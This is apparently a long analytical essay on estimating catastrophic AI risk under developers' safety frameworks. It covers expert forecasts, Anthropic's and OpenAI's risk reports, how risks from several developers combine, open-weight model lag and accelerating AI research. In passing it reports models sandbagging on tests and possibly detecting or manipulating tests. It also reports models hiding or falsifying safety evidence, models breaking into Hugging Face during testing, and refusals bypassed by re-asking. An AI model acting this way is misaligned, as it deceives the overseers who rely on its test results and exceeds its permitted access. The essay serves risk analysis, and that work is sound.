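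These probabilities include epidemics that would happen without AI's help. Subtracting the 0.3% baseline leaves an added risk of 0.95 percentage points without the safeguards and 0.1 with them, so by this estimate the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The subtraction is rough, partly because the baseline was the experts' ordinary forecast for 2028, which already included whatever AI they expected by then.

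The 0.4% figure is the closest thing to a published estimate of residual risk, but it is not an estimate for any framework. It assumes both the developers' measure and customer screening by DNA companies. No developer can promise that screening, so an analyst assuming full compliance would have to leave it out, and the remaining risk would presumably be higher. The cut-off is also far above OpenAI's. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people would not count toward the 0.4%, though OpenAI would consider it severe.

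Most of the experts also misjudged how capable AI already was, expecting that no model would match the best virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. Their conditional forecast could still be right, since it describes what would happen whenever a model reached that level. But experts who thought the ability was years away may have pictured a model that was also much better in other respects, and their 1.5% forecast may apply to that model instead.

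Experts may also assume some safeguards when they make a forecast. When the institute's 2026 panel gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, it was predicting the actual future, including whatever developers and governments would do to prevent one. Treating that 5% as the risk without safeguards, and then reducing it to reflect the frameworks, would count the same safeguards twice.

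### The developer's own judgment

A developer knows more about its models and safeguards than any outside expert does. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the catastrophic risk from its systems. The second report, which is 186 pages long, came out on August 14, 2026 and covers the period up to July 15.

The procedure is to break the overall claim into smaller ones and argue for each. For misalignment, Anthropic considers both the expected harm from known problems and the chance that it has missed others. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's attempt to reconstruct the reasoning, lists as one of the main claims that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is "very unlikely", a claim supported by four others. It also points out that a model that deliberately does badly on tests would be hard to detect, and that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the records of one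 recent security incident involving its Mythos 5 model.

The result is a rating in words. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four ratings went up from the February report, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic raised the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised the risk from known chemical and biological weapons because of a mistake. Its filters did not run on contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

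Nobody can convert these words into probabilities with any confidence. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". One reader might take that to mean 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 100,000. In climate science, the IPCC has a fixed scale for such phrases, on which "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%. Anthropic presumably means much less than that. Its "very unlikely" also describes only the chance that the misalignment exists, so an analyst who put a number on it would still have to multiply that number by the chance that the misalignment leads to a catastrophe.

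The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic thinks the risk from misalignment has gone up, but not whether it rose by half or tenfold. The ratings also depend on a company's willingness to judge itself harshly, and METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for automated research.

The judgment also reflects what Anthropic actually did. The months without filters raised the real risk, but a company that fully honored its framework would have had the filters running. To calculate implied risk, an analyst would have to subtract the risk added by that mistake and add the risk that Anthropic prevents through precautions it didn't promise.

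### Christiano's tenfold reduction

Paul Christiano's 2023 judgment that a very good policy could cut risk perhaps tenfold predates all of these studies and covers all catastrophic risks at once. In *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that people could fairly complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not being responsible, and that a more pessimistic person might expect a risk of 10% or more of a global catastrophe even if every developer had a very good policy. Neither figure is a forecast. A tenfold reduction leaves a 1% risk if the starting risk was 10%, and a 5% risk if it was 50%.

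Christiano made one numerical judgment about a real framework, Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023. The policy had a threshold at which stronger protections would become necessary, and he thought the chance that a model would reach it before causing an irreversible catastrophe was "well over 90%". Even with a timely warning, the developer still has to respond with good enough protections, and he expected most of the risk to come from failures at that stage.

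The commenter who disagreed with him first estimated a factor of about 1.15, then raised it to 1.25 after someone replied that national and international policies can have very large effects. The same commenter had also forecast that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%, but has since withdrawn that forecast. The factor changed so easily in conversation that it reflects little more than the commenter's current opinion.

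Christiano's tenfold reduction is the same size as the nine-tenths reduction in the biological survey, but this is weak confirmation at best. He was considering all catastrophic risks, while the surveyed experts were considering only one, and both assumed government help that no developer's framework can provide.

### Why a quality score won't do instead

Quality scores such as SaferAI's can't be used as probabilities, partly because they don't measure how dangerous the models are. If Anthropic trained a far more dangerous model and left its framework unchanged, its score would stay the same while the risk rose. Cohere could have the worst framework of the twelve and still pose very little risk if its models can't do anything dangerous.

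The scores also add criteria together even where the risks multiply. Suppose two developers each meet nine of ten equally weighted criteria. One hasn't said who approves changes to its framework, and the other hasn't promised to secure its weights. Both score 90%, but if someone steals the second developer's model, its filters, monitoring and checks on users all stop working at once.

A score could still help the analyst set one input, the range for how well a safeguard will work. A vaguely worded promise is a reason to widen that range, as with the chance of theft in the earlier example.

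### Whether such numbers are worth having

Many of the objections to these estimates come from the people who make them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and describe their results as illustrations, not predictions. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents, and it assumes that defences stay the same while attackers improve, although defenders use AI too. Critics could also reasonably worry that readers will mistake a published figure such as 0.14% for a measurement, and that a developer could choose its assumptions to get the answer it wants.

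SaferAI answers with an example from nuclear power. Before 1975, regulators relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. When experts realized that a melting core could breach those barriers, regulators had to argue that such an accident was improbable, so they needed to estimate its probability. The first systematic study, WASH-1400, drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of it. But WASH-1400 had found that apparently minor faults were a bigger danger than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that same year developed from faults of that kind.

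A commenter on SaferAI's account doubts that the comparison holds, because they think the nuclear estimates relied much more on modelling. For AI, the commenter would rather show experts the actual AI model and ask how much damage it will do in a year. The experts would know more about it than they could learn from two test scores, and they could allow for effects that multiplication leaves out, such as a rush of new attackers once an attack becomes profitable. The commenter still wants experts to explain their reasoning, with explicit models if they like, because that makes their forecasts easier to check.

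The two sides disagree about how to estimate the risk, and neither has much of a track record. The scenario models are untested, and the biologists who answered directly misjudged the state of AI by about five years. It would be sensible to use both methods and see how far apart the answers are.

The stronger argument for using numbers is that developers' decisions already assume them. When OpenAI released Astra, it concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It could hardly have concluded this if it put the chance of thousands of deaths at 5% a year. Its leaders would accept some lower probability, and they must have believed that Astra's risk was below it. Writing that number down adds no uncertainty, and it lets other people dispute it.

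The reply doesn't make a bad estimate good, but an analyst can check which conclusions hold when the inputs change. Anterola and colleagues start from $500 billion a year in global damage from cybercrime. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and all their results change in proportion to it. At the bottom of that range, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would still add about $14 billion a year. Even if the analyst counted only the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024, the addition would be about $2.3 billion. Their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year therefore holds in all these cases. They also find that restricting the model to vetted users would bring the figure below $1 billion, but at the top of the range it could be above or below that.

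## Combining the developers' risks into one figure

Adding together different AI developers' annual probabilities of catastrophe doesn't always give the total risk. If a terrorist group could get the same help from any of four poorly protected models, the four together might be hardly more dangerous than one. But if each of the four could escape its developer's control, the danger would be roughly four times that from one model.

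### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

Economists met the same problem when they studied public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't help to provide them. They traditionally assumed that the amount available to everyone was the sum of what each person contributed. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides, and under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest.

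Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a walled city. Its safety may depend on the total work the builders put into the wall (the sum), on the wall's height at its lowest point (the weakest link) or, if the city has several walls, on the height of the highest one (the best effort). Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in *Global Public Goods*, list the rule for combining contributions as one of four properties that affect how well the world supplies global public goods. Progress on cutting emissions depends on the sum of all countries' cuts. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the disease can spread again from the last country that has it. Inventing a vaccine depends on the best effort, because one successful laboratory is enough.

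Each of the three rules applies to some part of AI safety. The total risk from accidents and loss of control is roughly the sum of the developers' individual risks, because each poorly protected model adds its own.

The combined risk from misuse depends largely on the model that is easiest to exploit for serious harm, because an attacker needs only one that is both capable enough and poorly protected. Good filters on the other models may therefore not help much. A small model with no filters doesn't add to the risk of biological weapons if it isn't capable enough to help anyone make one.

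The best-effort rule applies mostly to defence. If one company's model finds a flaw in widely used software and its maintainers fix it, everyone is safer, whichever model an attacker uses. The same is true if a company publishes a method that makes models less likely to deceive people. Anthropic's plan to give policymakers advice on detecting new biological threats is a promise of this kind. An analyst should count it as reducing the risk from every developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

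Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and more severely under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can leave the work to others, because their own shortfall lowers the result for everyone. This is encouraging for misuse only if everyone cares about the result. Varian shows that the participant who gains least from reliability, relative to what it costs them, sets the level for everyone. The others have no reason to do more, because their extra effort would achieve nothing. For AI, that participant might be a company that attracts users by letting anyone download its models.

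Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people take part, since a larger group is likely to include someone worse. Suppose each company that builds a capable model has a 10% chance of protecting it badly. The chance that at least one company protects its model badly is then 34% with four companies and 72% with twelve. The misuse risk can therefore rise as more companies build capable models, even if the typical company is as careful as before.

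### The formula and its limits

Let p₁ be the annual probability that the first developer's models cause a catastrophe, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe in the year is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that a given developer causes no catastrophe. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that no developer causes one, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one developer does.

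Real developers' risks aren't independent, but P has a lower and an upper limit however the risks are related. P is at least as large as the largest single risk, because every year in which the riskiest developer causes a catastrophe counts toward P. P is no larger than the sum of the risks, because the sum counts a year with two catastrophes twice.

When the risks are small, the formula gives almost the same answer as the sum, since two separate catastrophes in one year would be very unlikely. Assuming independence therefore puts the estimate close to the top of the range. The formula and the sum differ much more when the risks are large. For four developers with a 30% risk each, the sum is an impossible 120%, and the formula gives 76%.

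The limits are also closer together than they might seem. With twelve developers, the sum can't be more than twelve times the largest single risk, and it is usually much closer to that risk because some developers are riskier than others. The estimates for individual developers can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so errors in them probably affect the total more than the overlap between risks does. The overlap matters more for working out whose safeguards would reduce the total.

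### Four developers

In a hypothetical example, developers A, B and C fully honor their safety frameworks, which leaves annual risks of 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2%. Developer D has an equally capable model but no framework, and its annual risk is 1.0%.

If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.99), or about 1.4%. If they overlap completely, it is 1.0%. Complete overlap means that whenever A's, B's or C's model would have led to a catastrophe, D's would have too, for example because the same attackers would have succeeded using D's.

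| | Independent risks | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| A, B and C cut their risks to zero | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| D adopts A's safeguards and reaches 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The combined risk may well fall between the columns' figures, because different kinds of risk combine differently. Suppose half of each developer's risk comes from misuse, which overlaps completely across developers, and half from loss of control, which is independent across developers. The combined misuse risk is then D's 0.5%, the combined loss-of-control risk is about 0.7%, and the total is about 1.2%.

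Perfect safeguards at A, B and C would lower the total by 0.4 percentage points at most and might not lower it at all. If D became only as careful as A, the total would fall by 0.8 or 0.9 points. Although three of the four developers have frameworks, those three account for less than a third of the risk even when the risks are independent.

Most of the implied risk in the example comes from a developer that has no safety framework. The promises that exist are fairly strong, and nobody has broken one. An analyst should therefore report how much of the total comes from developers without frameworks, since neither better compliance nor stricter wording would affect that share of the risk.

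Varian reaches a related conclusion about the law. In the weakest-link case, it isn't generally enough to make participants pay for a failure regardless of how careful they were. A court has to set a minimum standard of care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it. Anthropic likewise thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if outside bodies decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

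### Why market share and compute are poor weights

Weighting each developer's risk by its market share understates the total risk, because a small developer like D gets little weight however large its risk is. Suppose A has 45% of the market, B 30%, C 23% and D 2%. The weighted average is then about 0.14%. But D alone creates a risk of 1.0%, so the total must be at least that much, and the average is about a seventh of this minimum.

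Different weights wouldn't solve this. The true total is at least as large as the largest single risk, which no weighted average can exceed. The average is right only in special cases, such as when D gets all the weight and the risks overlap completely.

Market share also has little to do with how dangerous a model is if misused. A single group of attackers makes no visible difference to a company's share of users, and people who download a model can run it on their own computers without paying the developer.

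Compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is too loosely related to capability to be a better guide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after about 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. xAI's Grok 4, released about half a year earlier, scored 147.4 after an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI calls the Grok estimate speculative, but even if it is several times too high, xAI used far more compute for about the same score. Weighting by compute would make Moonshot's model count for about one eighty-sixth as much as xAI's.

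Usage figures still help estimate the risk of accidents, which depends on how many people a model reaches. The analyst should use them when estimating each developer's risk, then combine the results without weighting them by usage again.

### Attackers who switch models

In the table above, nothing changes for A, B and C when D improves. This is probably wrong for misuse, because some attackers who would have used D's model would look for another one.

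Suppose all the risk in the example comes from misuse by 100 groups, with 25 using each model. Each group using D's model has a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, which accounts for D's 1.0% risk. Each group using C's model has a 1 in 12,500 chance, and each group using A's or B's has a 1 in 25,000 chance.

D now adopts A's safeguards. If its 25 groups keep using D's model, the total falls to about 0.5%, as in the table. If they switch to C's model, which is now the least protected, the total is about 0.6%. C's risk doubles to 0.4% in that case, even though C has kept every promise and changed nothing.

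Switching makes a much bigger difference when A, B and C improve. In the simple calculation, perfect safeguards at all three would leave only D's 1.0%. But those safeguards would block 75 groups, and any that switched to D's model would have a better chance of succeeding than before. The total would rise to about 2% if 25 of them switched and about 4% if all 75 did. In this example, the safeguards reduce the total only if fewer than ten of the blocked groups switch to D.

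The real effect is likely to be less perverse. Attackers who chose A's model may have done so because it was better, and they would achieve less with D's. Others would give up. GovAI also points out that bad actors might use a well-known model because they don't know which one is riskiest. Still, the example shows that safeguards that work perfectly on one company's models can reduce total risk by much less, or even increase it.

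The upper and lower limits still hold at any given moment. What the analyst can't do is change one developer's risk and leave the others as they were. For misuse, it would be better to start with the attackers than with the developers. The analyst would estimate how many groups there are, which model each would choose given everyone's safeguards, and how likely it would be to succeed with that model. The misuse risk is then approximately

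n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … + nₙqₙ

where n₁ is the number of groups using the first developer's model and q₁ is each group's chance of causing a catastrophe with it. Each developer's safeguards affect its own q but everyone's n. This method also counts each attacker only once, whereas separate estimates for four developers could easily include the same group four times.

### Failures with a common cause

Developers can also fail together. If two developers each have a 0.1% annual risk and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both have a catastrophe in the same year is 1 in 1,000,000. That chance rises to 1 in 1,000 if every failure comes from a flaw they share.

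The shared flaw lowers the combined figure without changing the expected number of catastrophes. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.2% when the causes are unrelated and 0.1% when they are the same, because the catastrophes then happen in the same years. Those years are worse, but the chance of at least one catastrophe doesn't reflect this. Reporting the probability at several severity cut-offs would help, because two simultaneous disasters are more likely to pass a high cut-off than either one alone.

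A shared flaw in the evidence would make the estimates for several developers too low at once. Developers test for dangerous abilities in broadly similar ways. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations on misaligned models, partly because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If one company's model learned to do this, models from other companies that train and test in similar ways might learn it too.

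Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests A, B and C rely on miss something important, in which case each of their risks is ten times higher than they think. D doesn't use the tests, so its risk stays at 1.0%. If the tests work, the total is 1.4%, and if they don't, it is about 4.9%. The average is about 1.7%, not much above the original estimate of 1.4%, even though there is a one in ten chance that the risk is more than three times that estimate. If A, B and C each used a different test with an independent 10% chance of failing, all three tests would fail together only one time in 1,000.

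This problem may grow as developers use AI to check AI. Anthropic expects that once models can automate research, they might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be good at hiding or falsifying evidence. It recommends that developers then consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect. If several companies used the same deceptive model to review their safety work, it could corrupt all of their conclusions.

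Models can also be related because one was trained on another's answers, a practice called "distilling". The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, some hidden faults in Anthropic's models might reappear in Moonshot's. Anthropic's filters and monitoring would not carry over, because they run separately from the model.

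### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

In the example, Developer D's model is as capable as the others. In reality, the least protected models usually trail the best ones by some months. Many of these least protected models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The length of the delay largely determines how much the safeguards of companies like A, B and C can reduce misuse.

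*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. The most capable open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

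The gap may not have kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap has widened. But closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out. AISI warned that its findings didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. In July, a joint British and American government evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tests.

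Estimates for general ability vary more. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune their models for public benchmarks, on purpose or by accident, so the larger gap may be more accurate.

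The most recent estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, no open-weight model had overtaken it, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The lag is shortest on the day of a release and grows until the next one, so a release-day figure makes open-weight models look closer than they usually are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

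The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon has a safety framework, so an analyst can't assume that every open-weight model comes from a developer without one.

Once open-weight models catch up, they do little to stop attackers. Users can run them without the developer's filters and, according to AISI, can often easily undo their training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

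Switching to these models needn't cost attackers more, either. According to AISI, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

In another illustrative example, A releases the first model with some dangerous ability on January 1, with safeguards that keep the risk from that ability at an annual rate of 0.1%. Six months later, D publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Every attacker can use it, so the rate rises to 1.0%. The risk over the year is about 0.55%. It would have been 1.0% if A's safeguards had been as weak as D's, so A's safeguards removed 0.45 percentage points. If D had followed after only three months, they would have removed only about 0.23 points. In either case, they would do almost nothing to reduce misuse of that ability the following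 year, though they might still reduce misuse of other abilities that A's newer models had and D's lacked.

The delay reduces risk more if people use it to prepare. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before attackers have similar tools. If defenders fixed enough flaws in the first six months to halve the risk from D's model, the total for the year would fall from 0.55% to 0.3%. Finding the flaws is a best-effort contribution, since one company's model could find them for everyone.

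Fixing flaws can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Biology is harder to judge, because these studies measured the lag in cyber or general ability, and AISI cautions against applying its results to anything else.

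## Projecting the risk forward in time

In the four-developer example, the combined risk of about 1.4% covers only one year. To calculate the risk over a longer period, an analyst also has to estimate how fast models will improve and which safeguards developers will have to add as that happens.

### From annual risk to cumulative risk

Let p₁ be the probability of a catastrophe in the first year, p₂ the probability in the second year if there was none in the first, and so on. The probability of at least one catastrophe within t years is

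P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ)

This is the formula for combining independent developers, with years in place of companies. Starting from 1.4%, it gives these results:

| Annual risk | Risk in the tenth year | Cumulative risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1.4% | 13% |
| Grows by 20% a year | 7.2% | 31% |
| Falls by 20% a year | 0.2% | 6% |

Every row uses the same frameworks and first-year estimate, but the highest ten-year figure is five times the lowest. Over two years, the same assumptions give 2.5% to 3.1%, so the growth rate hardly matters at first.

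Better frameworks alone would be unlikely to produce the falling case, because Developer D, which has no framework, accounts for 1.0 of the 1.4 percentage points of annual risk. If the risks from A, B and C fall by 20% a year and D's stays the same, the ten-year risk is 11%, not much below the 13% for constant risk. If D's risk instead grows by 20% a year while the others' still fall, the ten-year risk is about 25%.

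### Why the risk moves in steps

Under real frameworks, the risk would rise until a model crossed a capability threshold, drop when the developer added safeguards, and then rise again, rather than following smooth curves like these.

Suppose the risk from one developer's models doubles every year that its safeguards stay the same, and the new safeguards at each threshold remove nine-tenths of the risk. If the models cross a threshold every three years, the risk rises eightfold and then falls by nine-tenths, so each peak is 20% lower than the last. If they cross one every four years, the risk rises sixteenfold before the same reduction, so each peak is 1.6 times as high as the last. The developer honors its framework in both cases. Whether the risk rises or falls in the long run depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how much risk the safeguards at each one remove.

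If AI progress sped up, models would become dangerous sooner but would also cross the thresholds sooner, so the risk would peak no higher as long as the safeguards were ready in time. But people need time to build and test safeguards. If they finish six months late, the risk overshoots by about 40% when it doubles every year, and by 100% when it doubles every six months. A developer that has promised to halt until its safeguards are ready avoids this overshoot, but one that has promised only a programme of safety work may not.

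Faster progress also means models cross the framework's last threshold sooner. After that, the framework requires no further reductions in risk.

### What "constant effort" would mean

Climate analysts also have to project emissions beyond the last year a pledge covers. Climate Action Tracker assumes constant effort, meaning that each region keeps its rank among published emissions scenarios. AI analysts have no comparable collection of scenarios, and they could reasonably interpret "constant effort" in several ways.

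For example, a developer's models might create a 1% annual risk of catastrophe without safeguards and 0.1% with a filter that stops nine in ten catastrophes. Some years later, its newer models might create a 10% annual risk without safeguards. If the developer keeps the same filter, and attackers have learned to get past it half the time, the residual risk is 5%. If the developer improves the filter so that it still stops nine in ten, the residual risk is 1%. To hold the residual risk at 0.1%, the developer would need safeguards that stop 99 in 100. Each case could be described as constant effort, but the highest residual risk is fifty times the lowest.

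The frameworks don't settle which interpretation to use. Anthropic's promise to maintain "equally or more robust measures" against known biological and chemical weapons is closest to keeping the same filter. OpenAI's promise to minimize risk sufficiently is closer to keeping the residual risk constant. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, and thinks this will let its safeguards improve along with its models' capabilities. If so, it would be reasonable to assume that safeguards keep stopping the same proportion of catastrophes. That assumption would fail if the models doing the security work were misaligned.

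The problem is worst at the top thresholds, where the frameworks don't specify adequate safeguards. For models that can automate research, Anthropic lists the work it will do but writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Its earlier policies listed the controls that future capability levels would require, but Anthropic has since dropped this approach as too rigid. In March 2025 it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below, partly because capability thresholds don't fall neatly into levels.

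These are sensible reasons, since nobody knows exactly which safeguards will work on models that don't exist yet. But they leave an analyst with nothing definite to hold constant. Beyond the last threshold with specified safeguards, a range would be more honest than a single estimate. The analyst could calculate the low end by assuming that safeguards keep stopping the same proportion of catastrophes, and the high end by assuming that developers add no new safeguards.

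### How fast capabilities are growing

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

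The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

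When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. An analyst estimating the combined risk can't assume that every developer is speeding up as much as Anthropic.

Public data can also hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in pace. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's newer internal models are included.

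Readers can't check most of the case for METR's conclusions. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The forecasts would be especially useful for projecting risk.

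If METR is right, the growing case in the table may understate the risk. A risk that grew by 20% a year at the old pace of AI progress would grow by 44% a year at twice the pace (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), if a given amount of progress always multiplies the risk by the same factor. The cumulative risk over ten years would be about 74% instead of 31%. The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how risk grows with capability, but the example shows how sensitive a long projection is to the pace of progress.

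### Whether the acceleration will compound

It may be wrong to assume a steady growth rate of any size. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. An example in Anthropic's policy helps explain why. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. If computing power still only triples, the algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

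*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) similarly finds that algorithms are improving about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that this matters about as much as their labour. Doubling or tripling the rate of discovery without more computing power would then take four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers use up the easiest ideas first, Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

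If better models make researchers faster still, and those researchers build better models sooner, the acceleration could compound. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year under a naive extrapolation.

The calculation assumes a very simple relationship between labour, computing power and discovery, and Cotra describes the factor of ten as very uncertain. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration, but the details are redacted. METR also reported that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

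Forecasters have underestimated the pace before. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. An analyst should therefore include a case in which the growth rate itself increases, rather than treat the table's growing case as the worst one.

### When Anthropic's threshold was met

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if the company either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. Its August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed.

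Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that they calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

Anthropic's view changed in early November, as it revised its filing to sell shares to the public. On November 2 it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also dropped a statement that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. Zinner points out that the November 9 and November 10 statements can both be true, because the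 first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of Anthropic's research.

Counting expected progress makes sense because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waited for them would add its safeguards late. Anthropic acknowledged in its amended filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check a threshold based on private forecasts, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing how much acceleration it expects, or when.

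Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to security research, monitoring, alignment tests and public reports, all of which may reduce the risk. An analyst projecting the risk forward would have to estimate the size of any reduction, and allow for the possibility that the risk keeps rising while Anthropic completes the work.

### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's Astra shows how quickly a risk can rise and then fall. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model crosses this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

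OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This slowdown therefore counts towards full compliance, whereas Anthropic's voluntary delay in November does not.

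On August 18, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. After its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run, and had built a monitoring system that needed about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

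OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise its framework to cover all of training as well as release. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that much of the existing text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the company's models.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. In one test, Astra had attacked 20 recently disclosed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders.

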